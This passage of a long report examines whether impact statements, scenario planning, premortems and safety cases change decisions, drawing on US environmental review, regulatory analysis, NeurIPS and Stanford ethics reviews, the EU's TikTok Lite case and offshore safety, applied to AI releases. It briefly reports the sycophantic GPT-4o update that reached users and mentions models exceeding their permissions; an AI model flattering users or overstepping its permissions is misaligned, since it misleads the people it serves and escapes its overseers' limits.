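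Before the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI staff had already thought of sycophancy, and researchers were working on related problems, but the company turned the concern into a launch test only after the harm had reached users. A written scenario might have helped more than a conversation, for example if it had named a person responsible for building the test. However, OpenAI already had a written specification for how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy, and this was not enough to get a test built before launch.

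The reply also applies mainly to scenarios about what a model could do, or help someone do, in a single session. All the dangers that led to decisive tests in these cases were of this kind, such as planning an attack, finding a software flaw or exceeding the model's permissions. Testers can try these before launch, but they can't observe in a laboratory whether banks will make the same mistake, employers will stop hiring juniors or a rival will cut short its safety work. There is usually no test for such effects, so scenarios about them mostly lack even the indirect influence, through the choice of tests, that their defenders claim.

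Developers can measure the early part of some second-order effects. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, for example, but sycophancy shows up in a few hundred conversations. The developer of the invented software-repair agent could run it on 50 open-source projects and count how many reports each would receive, without sending any. The counts would show whether a backlog was likely, though not whether criminals would exploit it. The developer could then present these numbers at the launch meeting, where, on the evidence of these ten cases, test results get more attention than predictions.

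## What mandatory impact statements have changed in other fields

In most of those ten cases, nobody outside the company could delay the launch over a thin, late or missing analysis. Some other fields give outsiders that power. US federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements since 1970 and economic analyses of major regulations since 1981. More recently, an AI research conference, a funding programme at Stanford University and the European Union's law on online platforms introduced similar duties. Researchers have studied the results in each field, but have measured the documents' quality much more often than their effect on decisions.

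### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a US federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or authorising a railway. The agency must compare its proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing, and consider public comments on a draft. The duty is procedural, so an agency may still proceed with a harmful action once it has properly described the harm.

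In the law's first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 of these statements. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987), in *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking*, studied what such statements contain and how accurate they are. From a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, they chose 29 whose projects had gone ahead, including dams, highways, housing developments and energy projects. These 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Field teams gathered existing records, carried out 120 interviews and compared 239 impacts with the agencies' predictions. Culhane also describes this audit in a chapter of Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987).

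| What the audit found | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast, or complicated but basically accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Consistent with a forecast too vague to be wrong | 64 | 27% |
| Obvious, not yet due, or correctly forecast as no impact | 21 | 9% |
| Larger or smaller than forecast, or otherwise doubtful | 65 | 27% |
| Contradicted the forecast, or a harm missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

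Few forecasts were plainly wrong, partly because agencies wrote little that anyone could check. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts contained numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability. In St. Paul, Minnesota, the statement for a housing development said that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the new residents' children, which would have been correct whether enrolment at the local school fell or doubled.

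Some of the clearest mistakes were about how people would behave. The Army Corps of Engineers justified the cost of deepening a shipping channel near Boston by predicting that deeper tankers would use it. The Corps deepened the channel as planned, but the number of deep ships fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25, because the power station that had been their main customer closed. In Virginia, the impact statement for a housing estate ruled out any possibility that bullets would overshoot a nearby firing range, but in 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and yards there.

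Controversial forecasts were the least accurate, scoring 2.29 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for all impacts. This is a problem for anyone who hopes an impact statement will settle an argument. Economic forecasts also scored below average, at 2.51.

The audit relied on existing records, which had adequate quantified data for only 53% of the impacts. Agencies often didn't know what effects their own projects had had, so they could hardly learn from their mistakes. Even perfect data on the accuracy of a forecast would not show whether it had changed the project.

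### Whether environmental statements altered projects

The audit's best evidence on this question concerns mitigation, the measures an agency promises in order to reduce harm. The researchers checked 35 of these promises and rated 22 as closely kept. In the Boston project, the Corps had to blast rock near petroleum storage tanks. It promised to keep vibration at the nearest building on shore below 0.5 inches per second, a stricter limit than usual, and hired a consultant to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23. One reached 0.53, about what the consultant measured when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor.

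A written, numerical promise therefore seems to have governed how the Corps worked. But the audit can't show that the Corps would have blasted less carefully without the statement, because it has no record of the plan before the analysis began. It also left out every project that an agency abandoned, since the researchers could only check the impacts of projects that went ahead. It would therefore have missed any case in which writing a statement persuaded an agency to drop a bad proposal, which is the strongest effect a statement can have. Counts based on published system cards likewise leave out systems that developers decided not to release.

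Culhane describes two other ways the law might have improved decisions, even if the forecasts were poor. Agencies that had to write statements hired staff who cared about the environment, and the public could criticise plans that officials had previously discussed among themselves. The new staff and the public criticism could change a project long before the final statement, but they would not raise the statement's accuracy score.

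The process is expensive. In the same volume, Thompson and Wetzel, two officials in Montana's energy division, note that studies for a power line of 50 miles or less sometimes cost over $500,000 in 1985 dollars. The White House Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, a year longer than the time between the launches of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. That average doesn't measure how much the law delays projects, because agencies also spend those years on design, funding and other permits. Estimating the delay fairly would require a comparison with similar projects that didn't need a statement, but projects without one are usually smaller or less harmful.

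### How far downstream an agency must look

The US Supreme Court ruled on second-order effects in 2025, in a case about a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The line was meant mainly to carry crude oil. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved it, and environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the decision. A federal appeals court threw out the approval in 2023, partly because it thought the Board should have examined effects further along the chain, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as more oil drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast.

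On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, as ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports. The Court held that NEPA doesn't require an agency to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one it is approving. Courts must also defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its statement if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*. A court that finds a statement inadequate need not always cancel the approval while the agency corrects it, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

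A sensible argument for this is that the Board has no authority over oil wells or refineries, so it could do little with a detailed account of their pollution except refuse the railway altogether. A duty to follow every consequence would also have no natural end, and opponents could always find one the agency had left out. But drilling more oil is the obvious response to cheaper transport, and if each agency considers only its own project, none has to consider the combined effect. EU Model Reports have much the same problem because each covers only one developer.

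An AI developer might use the same argument to leave out job losses, since it doesn't decide whom its customers dismiss. But a developer can choose its customers and set terms of use, which gives it more influence over downstream effects than a railway regulator has over a refinery. The ruling also leaves agencies free to study more effects than they must, and mainly removes the threat that a court will make them do so.

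The case shows how hard it is to count a court's intervention as a success. The 2023 decision left the railway without approval for almost two years, which was a large effect. But the appeals court had faulted the analysis, and a longer document might have led to the same railway.

### Economic analysis of regulations

Since 1981, US presidents have required executive-branch agencies to weigh the benefits and costs of each major new regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, reviews the analysis and can ask for changes. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008), a review of the research on whether such analysis works, reports that OMB reviewed 600 rules in 2006, in an average of 56 days. OMB accepted 27% as they were and 69% with changes, while agencies withdrew the other 4% or had submitted them improperly.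 The changes to the 69% may include anything from a new safety standard to a reworded paragraph.

The best single example of an impact analysis changing a decision is the US rule on lead in petrol. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 planning to eliminate the rule, which was phasing out lead. Economists then estimated the effects of lead on blood pressure, children's health and car maintenance. They found that a stricter rule would bring net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years, at a cost to refineries of less than $2 billion. The administration adopted a much tighter limit than the one it inherited. The economists also improved the rule's design by showing that refiners would save about $200 million if they could bank credits for removing lead early.

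This is unusually strong evidence because we know what the administration intended before it read the analysis, and it did the opposite afterward. The account of why it changed its mind comes partly from Christopher DeMuth, who ran OMB's review of the rule and had some reason to credit the analysis. But it is hard to think of another explanation for such a complete reversal.

Broader studies find smaller effects. Richard Morgenstern asked economists about 12 environmental regulations they had worked on, and they said analysis had cut costs in all 12 cases and raised benefits in five. They were judging their own work, so they were probably somewhat optimistic. They also said analysis mostly influenced details, such as how strict a rule should be, and seldom led the agency to consider an entirely different solution.

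Scott Farrow used data on 69 regulations proposed between 1967 and 1991 to test whether economic analysis had guided decisions. If it had, the rules that the government rejected should have cost much more per life saved than those it adopted. They cost only slightly more, and final rules were no better value than proposed ones. But the sample includes 14 years before economic analysis was required in 1981, and it leaves out rules that agencies never proposed because they expected OMB to object. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrent effect could be the most important function of economic analysis, and few statistical studies would detect it.

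Poor analysis explains part of the weak result. In a sample of 74 analyses of US environmental rules, 69% gave no figure for net benefits. Agencies also did not get noticeably better with practice. Reviewers checked each analysis against a list of 76 items, and the average score was 30.0 up to the end of 1990 and 30.5 afterwards. European Commission assessments were weaker on most of the items that Hahn and Tetlock compare. For example, 19% gave a best estimate of total costs, compared with 65% of the American ones, although the two studies used different standards.

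Good estimates don't guarantee a good decision either. For 14 of 95 major US rules issued between 1995 and 2005, the agencies' own figures implied that costs would exceed benefits. The government may have adopted these rules because it valued something that nobody could express in dollars, or because a law required them.

Hahn and Tetlock find only weak evidence that economic analysis has a large overall effect on regulation. They still favour more of it, because it is cheap compared with what it might save. An analysis and its review cost roughly $720,000 per major rule, or $72 million a year for 100 rules. A $72 million improvement to a single rule would cover that year's cost. They believe that many rules have improved by far more, but admit that they can't prove it.

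Later research has tried to study rules closer to the time when officials decide on them. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* looks at proposed rules, on the grounds that analysis is most likely to affect a rule before it is final. It also adds economic and civil rights regulations to the health, safety and environmental ones that earlier researchers had concentrated on. Studying proposed rules is better than studying final ones, though officials may have made the main choices before they publish a proposal.

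Few good retrospective studies have checked whether the analyses were right. OMB compared predictions with results for 47 rules and found that agencies were much more likely to overestimate benefits than to underestimate them. For a 1987 rule on formaldehyde, the predicted benefits were at least ten times the actual benefits, and the predicted costs were twice the actual costs. For a pesticide used on grapes, the predicted benefits were accurate, but the predicted costs were 20 times the actual costs. The 47 rules were not a random sample, and a later check found that small changes in which rules OMB included could drastically alter the conclusion. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, reviewed OMB's reports and related research and found only five rules with the retrospective analysis he was looking for, all issued by the agency that regulates road safety.

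### Impact statements at an AI conference

In 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, although they could reject one on ethical grounds. A year later, they replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed potential harms.

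Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and some consisted only of "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out, rising to 25% in theoretical research, where the organisers had said this was acceptable. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, but this tilt is what one would expect from authors trying to get a paper accepted. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, so groups that wanted to write at length could do so.

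Second-order effects got little attention. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. Almost two-thirds mentioned who might be affected, but only 6% discussed jobs or productivity at work. Only 10% mentioned timing, usually only to distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones. Some authors treated greater efficiency or accuracy as a benefit in itself, without explaining what people would do with it.

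NeurIPS announced its 2020 impact statement requirement when many projects were already well advanced, so most researchers had probably finished their work by the time they wrote about its consequences. That year was therefore not a fair test of whether a statement can change a study. In a small survey that Nanayakkara and colleagues describe, most respondents had spent less than two hours on their statements. It was also too early to tell whether anyone would choose a different research topic because of the requirement.

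The conference's ethics review had a more visible effect. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 13 otherwise strong papers for ethics advisers to examine. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic datasets. The published total doesn't separate dataset removals, which change the research, from statement revisions, which may only change how it is described. The 13 flagged papers were also a small number for a conference that accepted almost 1,900.

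### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tried to solve the timing problem by requiring the statement when researchers apply for funding. Applicants to the university's institute for human-centred AI must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reads the statements of projects the institute wants to fund, and the institute releases the money only after the review is complete. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

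*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the panel's first year, which covered six large grants and 35 small ones. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns. It eventually supported every project, so any effect it had came from changing them. One large grant was for AI tutoring systems, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The researchers had already written that they wanted to help teachers have more impact. When the panel pressed for specifics, they committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

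That is a rare example of a review that addressed a second-order effect through a concrete design choice, though a school could still buy the finished system and dismiss the teacher. The review of another project, on sensors that detect stress at work, produced a weaker safeguard. The panel worried that employers would use the sensors to monitor staff, so the researchers agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper about the project. Those explanations are unlikely to deter an employer who wants to monitor staff.

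Of the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, 23 replied to a survey, and 58% of them felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. Stanford CASBS, the university's centre for behavioural sciences, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure. If the review influenced none of the other 12 projects, the share across all 35 would be about 38%. Among respondents whom the panel had asked for a response, 67% felt that the review had influenced their design. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, which suggests that it was not a great burden.

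Bernstein and colleagues designed the review they were evaluating, but researchers from outside the panel and the funding programme carried out the interviews. They had no measure of what the applicants would have done without the review. Some applicants chose this grant because of the review, so they may have been unusually open to its advice. Nobody assessed whether the finished projects did less harm.

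Researchers writing the first statements also made a familiar mistake, naming a risk and then arguing that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by asking applicants to say what they would do about each risk and how the project's design reflected this. This small change to the form made it harder to write a statement that required no action. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the grants, later reported that the process had changed since 2020 and that setting it up had been administratively difficult.

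Stanford's results look better than those of NeurIPS, but besides the difference in timing, Stanford also had a panel, discussed the statements with researchers and controlled their funding. No study has tested these factors separately. The tutoring case suggests that the panel's questions mattered more than the written statement, since the statement the researchers wrote on their own was not specific enough to change anything.

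### Online platforms and TikTok Lite

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess whether their services create systemic risks, for example to children, public health or elections, at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. No regulator has to approve the assessment first, but the European Commission can demand to see it, suspend a feature in urgent cases, and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

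The Commission tested the second duty in April 2024, after TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points, which they could exchange for vouchers, for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. On 17 April, the Commission asked for the risk assessment within 24 hours, and TikTok did not supply it in time. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards because they might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok said that the rewards were only for adults and had a daily limit, but it suspended them itself two days later. In August, it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the commitment.

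This is a cancellation on the five-step scale for release decisions, though it came after launch. It took 105 days from the opening of the case. Because the assessment was missing, the Commission could act without first proving that the rewards had made anyone addicted. AI laws that require a document by the time of release could similarly let regulators act without first proving harm.

It is less clear what the assessment itself would have achieved. TikTok might have written a reassuring one before launch and released the feature anyway, leaving the Commission to dispute its quality. The threat of suspension and a large fine also explains TikTok's withdrawal of the feature better than any new insight into addiction does. Giving up a new feature in two countries was also a much smaller sacrifice than redesigning the main app would be.

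Platforms published their first full set of risk assessments in late 2024, more than a year after writing them. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of advocacy and research organisations, reviewed them in 2025. It found that companies focused much more on harmful material posted by users than on their own designs, such as the systems that recommend videos. It also found that they published too little data for outsiders to judge whether their safeguards worked. The network's members campaign for stricter enforcement, but readers can check both criticisms against the published documents. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether a company quietly dropped a feature because of its risk assessment.

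### Who made the change, and when

Staff can change a plan while they write the statement, a reviewer can demand changes before approval, and a court or regulator can step in afterwards. The table separates these because an improvement can seem to come from the statement when it came mainly from someone else's power to block the plan.

| Field | While drafting | Before approval | After approval or launch |
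|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | Possibly some promised mitigation; no record of earlier plans | Public comments, with no count of resulting changes | Court cancelled the Utah railway's approval; Supreme Court reversed this |
| Regulatory analysis | Stricter lead limit; lower costs in 12 rules, according to the economists involved | OMB accepted 69% of rules with changes in 2006, of unknown size | Not measured in these studies |
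| NeurIPS | None shown | Four papers rejected, seven accepted on conditions | None shown |
| Stanford review | Not measured separately | Specific commitments, such as a teacher in the room | None shown |
| Digital Services Act | Hidden from outsiders | No approval required | TikTok Lite rewards withdrawn |

The last column has the changes that are easiest to prove, because a court ruling or a Commission case has a date and a stated reason. But the court or regulator acted in those cases because a document was missing or too narrow, so we can learn little from them about whether a good document changes minds. The first column is probably incomplete, because officials who know that OMB will read their analysis have reason to drop a weak proposal early, and nobody publishes an impact statement for a rule that was never proposed.

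Changes made before approval are easier to observe than those made in drafting, and they still come early enough to affect the design. At Stanford and NeurIPS, someone outside the project team read the document while they could still withhold something the authors wanted, and asked for a specific change. The lead rule is the main exception, because the administration reversed its plan in response to its own analysis. That case is convincing only because the administration had made its original plan known before its economists finished the analysis.

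## What experiments and company studies show about scenario planning

Agencies and companies in those fields rarely recorded what they would have done without an impact statement. Experimenters can measure the difference a scenario makes by asking people for their judgements before and after they use it, or by comparing their judgements with those of people who never use one. Researchers have tested two business techniques this way. In scenario planning, an organisation tests its long-range plans against several descriptions of the future. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why.

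Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenario planning in the 1950s. The oil company Shell followed in the late 1960s and was the first company reported to use it, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, said they used it. The evidence on scenario planning only partly applies to AI releases, because companies' scenarios usually describe the world they may have to operate in, whereas a release scenario traces the effects of a company's own product.

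Supporters claim that scenario planning changes which possibilities people consider, changes what they choose, and improves results. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a team can think of a new danger and keep its plan anyway, or change the plan and do worse.

### Explaining a failure in advance

In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied how people explain events that haven't happened yet. Some participants imagined that an event had definitely occurred, while others considered that it might occur. Collins's *The premortem* reports that the first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

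The psychologist Gary Klein cited this experiment when he introduced the premortem to managers, but he described it incorrectly. He wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* that imagining that an event has already happened improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". A textbook chapter, *Perform a Project "Premortem" to Fix Problems Before They Happen*, also presents the figure as a gain in ability. If a team would normally list ten reasons why a launch might go wrong, the experiment suggests that it would list about 13 after assuming failure, but the three extra reasons could all be useless.

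In Klein's procedure, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until every reason is on record, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

For the invented software-repair agent, the leader might announce that a year after launch, criminals are exploiting more flaws than before. Specifying the failure matters because a team told only that "the product failed" will probably try to explain poor sales.

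One of Klein's examples suggests that a premortem can also get people to say what they already know, a benefit the 1989 experiment did not measure. During a premortem on software for military planners, a team member who had been silent until then said that it wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem would have helped less with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's staff were already discussing that risk.

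### Trials of the premortem

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. According to Collins, confidence in the plan fell about twice as much among students who did a premortem as among those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

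A fall in confidence is an improvement only if the students had been too confident, and whether the plan would have worked can't be judged from their ratings. The later rise could mean that the students improved the plan or merely that they felt better about it.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than among students who imagined the plan had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second trial, with 43 students, confidence changed by a similar amount whether people did the premortem alone or in groups, but a trial that small could easily miss a real difference.

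Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 trial is better evidence because it assessed the quality of people's ideas. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, which used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They also found more of the serious risks missed in the historical case that the exercise was based on.

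This is encouraging for a developer that wants to find unfamiliar risks, though the 101 participants formed at most 25 teams. The exercise used a case with known problems, which suits a method in which participants assume failure. Repeating it with a project that went well would show how often a premortem leads a team to spend money on problems that never occur.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of trials, three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined success. But they also attributed more of their imagined failures to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely than the others to act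 to improve their results, for example by doing more research or updating a prediction.

These were individuals with personal goals, and a company team may behave differently. Still, a developer's staff could easily blame reckless customers and irresponsible competitors in a premortem and leave out their own decision to release the agent to everyone at once. A premortem would improve if the team also had to say what it will do about each risk, a question used in Stanford's ethics review.

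Asking for a very long list may not help. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. The effect of listing thoughts depended both on their content and on how easily they came to mind. A team that struggles to think of a twelfth reason for failure might therefore mistake that difficulty for evidence that failure is unlikely.

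In a review of ways to reduce bias, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) recommend premortems, in which people imagine that their plan has already failed, because this brings to mind causes that people tend to miss when they look ahead. They add that more research is needed. Later trials support the view that premortems change what people think of, but few have followed a team long enough to see whether its plan worked better.

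### Students' choices after using scenarios

Research on scenario planning also started with students, and the early results conflict. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In a 1996 experiment, psychology undergraduates became more confident in forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. The two results are hard to compare because the business students knew more about what they were forecasting and only the 1996 experiment had a control group. Vivid detail tends to make an outcome seem more likely, which would fit the increase in confidence.

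*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports a test with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, people judge a test score more favourably when told that 74% of the answers were right than when told that 26% were wrong. The same bias could affect a release decision, because a filter that blocks 98% of dangerous requests can also be described as letting one in 50 through.

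Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have spent hours on an exercise may be inclined to think it helped them. The framing result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the students' opinion of their own work.

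### Experts' choices in three field experiments

Phadnis and colleagues studied whether scenarios affect people who make such judgements for a living. They ran three workshops for US transport agencies that were considering real investments in roads, railways, ports and other freight infrastructure. The participants included company executives and government planners, whom the agencies had invited for their knowledge of the region.

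A few days before the workshop, each expert recorded whether they thought the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned the experts at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the workshop.

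At a port considering 15 investments, experts had changed 288 of their 404 judgements by the end of the morning. A judgement counts as more favourable if the expert switched to supporting the investment, supported it more confidently or opposed it less confidently.

| Group's view of the investment in its scenario | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
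| Wasteful | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |
| All | 288 | 136 (47%) | 152 (53%) |

The experts therefore tended to move towards whatever suited the future they had just discussed. A developer that shows its executives a single scenario should expect them to lean similarly, towards launching if the scenario is rosy and against it if the scenario is a disaster. Whoever chooses the scenario has some influence over the decision before anyone discusses probabilities.

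There was no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some judgements would probably have changed anyway when the experts answered the same questions a few days later, so the scenarios may not have caused all 288 changes. The direction of the changes is harder to explain that way. But the experts whose judgements changed had also voted on whether the investments were useful, and some may have expressed the same new opinion in both their votes and their revised judgements.

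Experts who were certain beforehand changed their judgements less often. At the port, 37% of their judgements changed, compared with 71% of all judgements. In the workshop at a state transport department, the figures were 36% and 56%. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty can't become more favourable. People may also dismiss a future that doesn't match the one they expect. If so, scenarios will have the least influence on an executive who is already sure about a launch, and it would be better to present them before the company announces a date.

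Seeing all the scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident on average. Average confidence at the port was 81% both before the workshop and at the end, although 198 of the 285 judgements in that comparison had changed. At the state department, the share of recommendations in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%, but confidence didn't change significantly. Scenario planning therefore doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence reliably, at least after one day.

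Scenario planning did make flexible plans more popular. In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure without naming any projects. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% of recommendations. Support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%, and for the most flexible from 7% to 11%, though the last change could be due to chance.

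The questionnaire described how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at what interested the researchers. But the experts had seen the same wording before the workshop, so the hint alone can't easily explain the shift. An AI developer could make a comparable choice by starting with hosted access, which it can withdraw, before deciding whether to publish the weights.

Even these experiments measured only advice, for which the experts weren't accountable. The researchers did not compare what the agencies later built with what they would have built otherwise. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a scenario about a deregulated and globalised market that is said to have convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The article calls such examples anecdotal and says that evidence of an effect on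 executives' judgement is almost nonexistent.

### What participants had at stake

A scenario that changes students' minds in an experiment may not change the mind of an executive who has promised investors a launch in October, because the executive has something to lose and the students don't. The transport workshops show that experienced people change their judgements too, but those experts were advising someone else's agency and didn't have to cancel a project of their own.

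Higher stakes could also make scenarios more useful. Research reviewed by Soll and colleagues suggests that people who expect to explain a decision may put more effort into it and are better at ignoring money they have already spent. That would help a company that has just paid for an expensive training run. But accountability mainly helps when the mistake comes from laziness, and people who think harder can still rely on the wrong theory. An executive who has to defend a launch date might use the extra effort to find faults in the scenario.

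Researchers could learn more by observing launch meetings. Half of the people at a meeting, chosen at random, could privately record their preferred release option before reading the scenarios, and the other half could do so afterwards. A single meeting would include too few people to prove much, but several companies could pool their results over a few years.

### Whether companies that plan do better

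In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that firms that used scenario planning grew faster, earned higher returns on their capital and made more profit. But the success may have come first, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, since a profitable firm can afford planners. A well-run firm may also plan carefully and make money for other reasons. Comparing each firm's results before and after it adopted the method would help, though firms may adopt it just after hiring better managers.

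Other studies rely on what people inside an organisation believe. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, for example, concerns how agile people think their organisation is. Its literature review found no clear and consistent evidence that scenario planning makes organisations more agile in practice. Employees may notice improvements years before they show up in the accounts, but a lively workshop can also lead them to overestimate their organisation's agility.

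A meta-analysis would normally give a more reliable answer by combining the results of many studies. The literature review *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* could not include one because almost no studies had large samples and researchers lacked a common framework. Companies run the exercise in different ways and seldom publish what they decided. Their results also depend on competitors, prices and luck. *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* compares these difficulties with those of testing medical treatments and argues that management researchers can learn from medicine. A company with many similar divisions could follow that advice by randomly choosing which ones use scenarios first, but an AI developer with a few models a year has too few cases to do the same.

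### Shell and the 1973 oil crisis

Shell's response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 made scenario planning famous among companies. Shell had been using scenarios for several years, and its success in the crisis seemed to show their value. Phadnis and colleagues take this account from a 1985 article by Pierre Wack, one of Shell's planners. Wack was well placed to know what the planners had written and how managers reacted, but he also had an interest in showing that the work had mattered.

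Even if Wack's account is accurate, it covers only one company in one crisis. Other companies may have prepared thoroughly for events that never happened, and business schools have little reason to teach those cases. But Shell used scenarios continually, so the modest effects of a one-day workshop don't show that its planners were wrong about their own experience.

The fact that Shell described a price rise in advance also does not show that it acted on the description. A historian would need Shell's investment plans from before the scenarios, and dated records of what managers changed after reading them, to judge whether the scenarios altered the company's choices. To find out whether those choices improved its results, the historian would also have to compare Shell with rival oil companies that faced the same prices without scenarios.

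## What safety cases, emergency exercises and stress tests have changed

Shell's planners are said to have described an oil price rise before it happened, but it's hard to establish what the company did in response. More is known about organisations that foresaw a disaster, because investigators could read their files and question the people involved. Safety cases, emergency exercises and bank stress tests all describe a danger in writing before it occurs, and their effects have depended heavily on who had to act on the results.

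### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, a leak on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, caused explosions that killed 167 people. Britain then regulated offshore safety through detailed rules, which encouraged companies to comply with each rule rather than look for the dangers on their own platforms. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended a different approach. Since the 1990s, the operator of each installation has had to write a safety case showing that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risk to workers as far as is reasonably practicable. Operating without a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, became illegal after 30 November 1995. HSE could therefore stop an installation from operating legally by refusing to accept its safety case, a power that most readers of impact statements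 lack.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives an early estimate of the regulations' effect. At 13 installations with usable figures, operators expected four deaths a year before their planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%. Three old installations accounted for 82% of the reduction. The operators calculated these figures themselves, and some of the work was still to come, so the fall was predicted rather than observed. Some of the work also had commercial motives, such as reorganising production.

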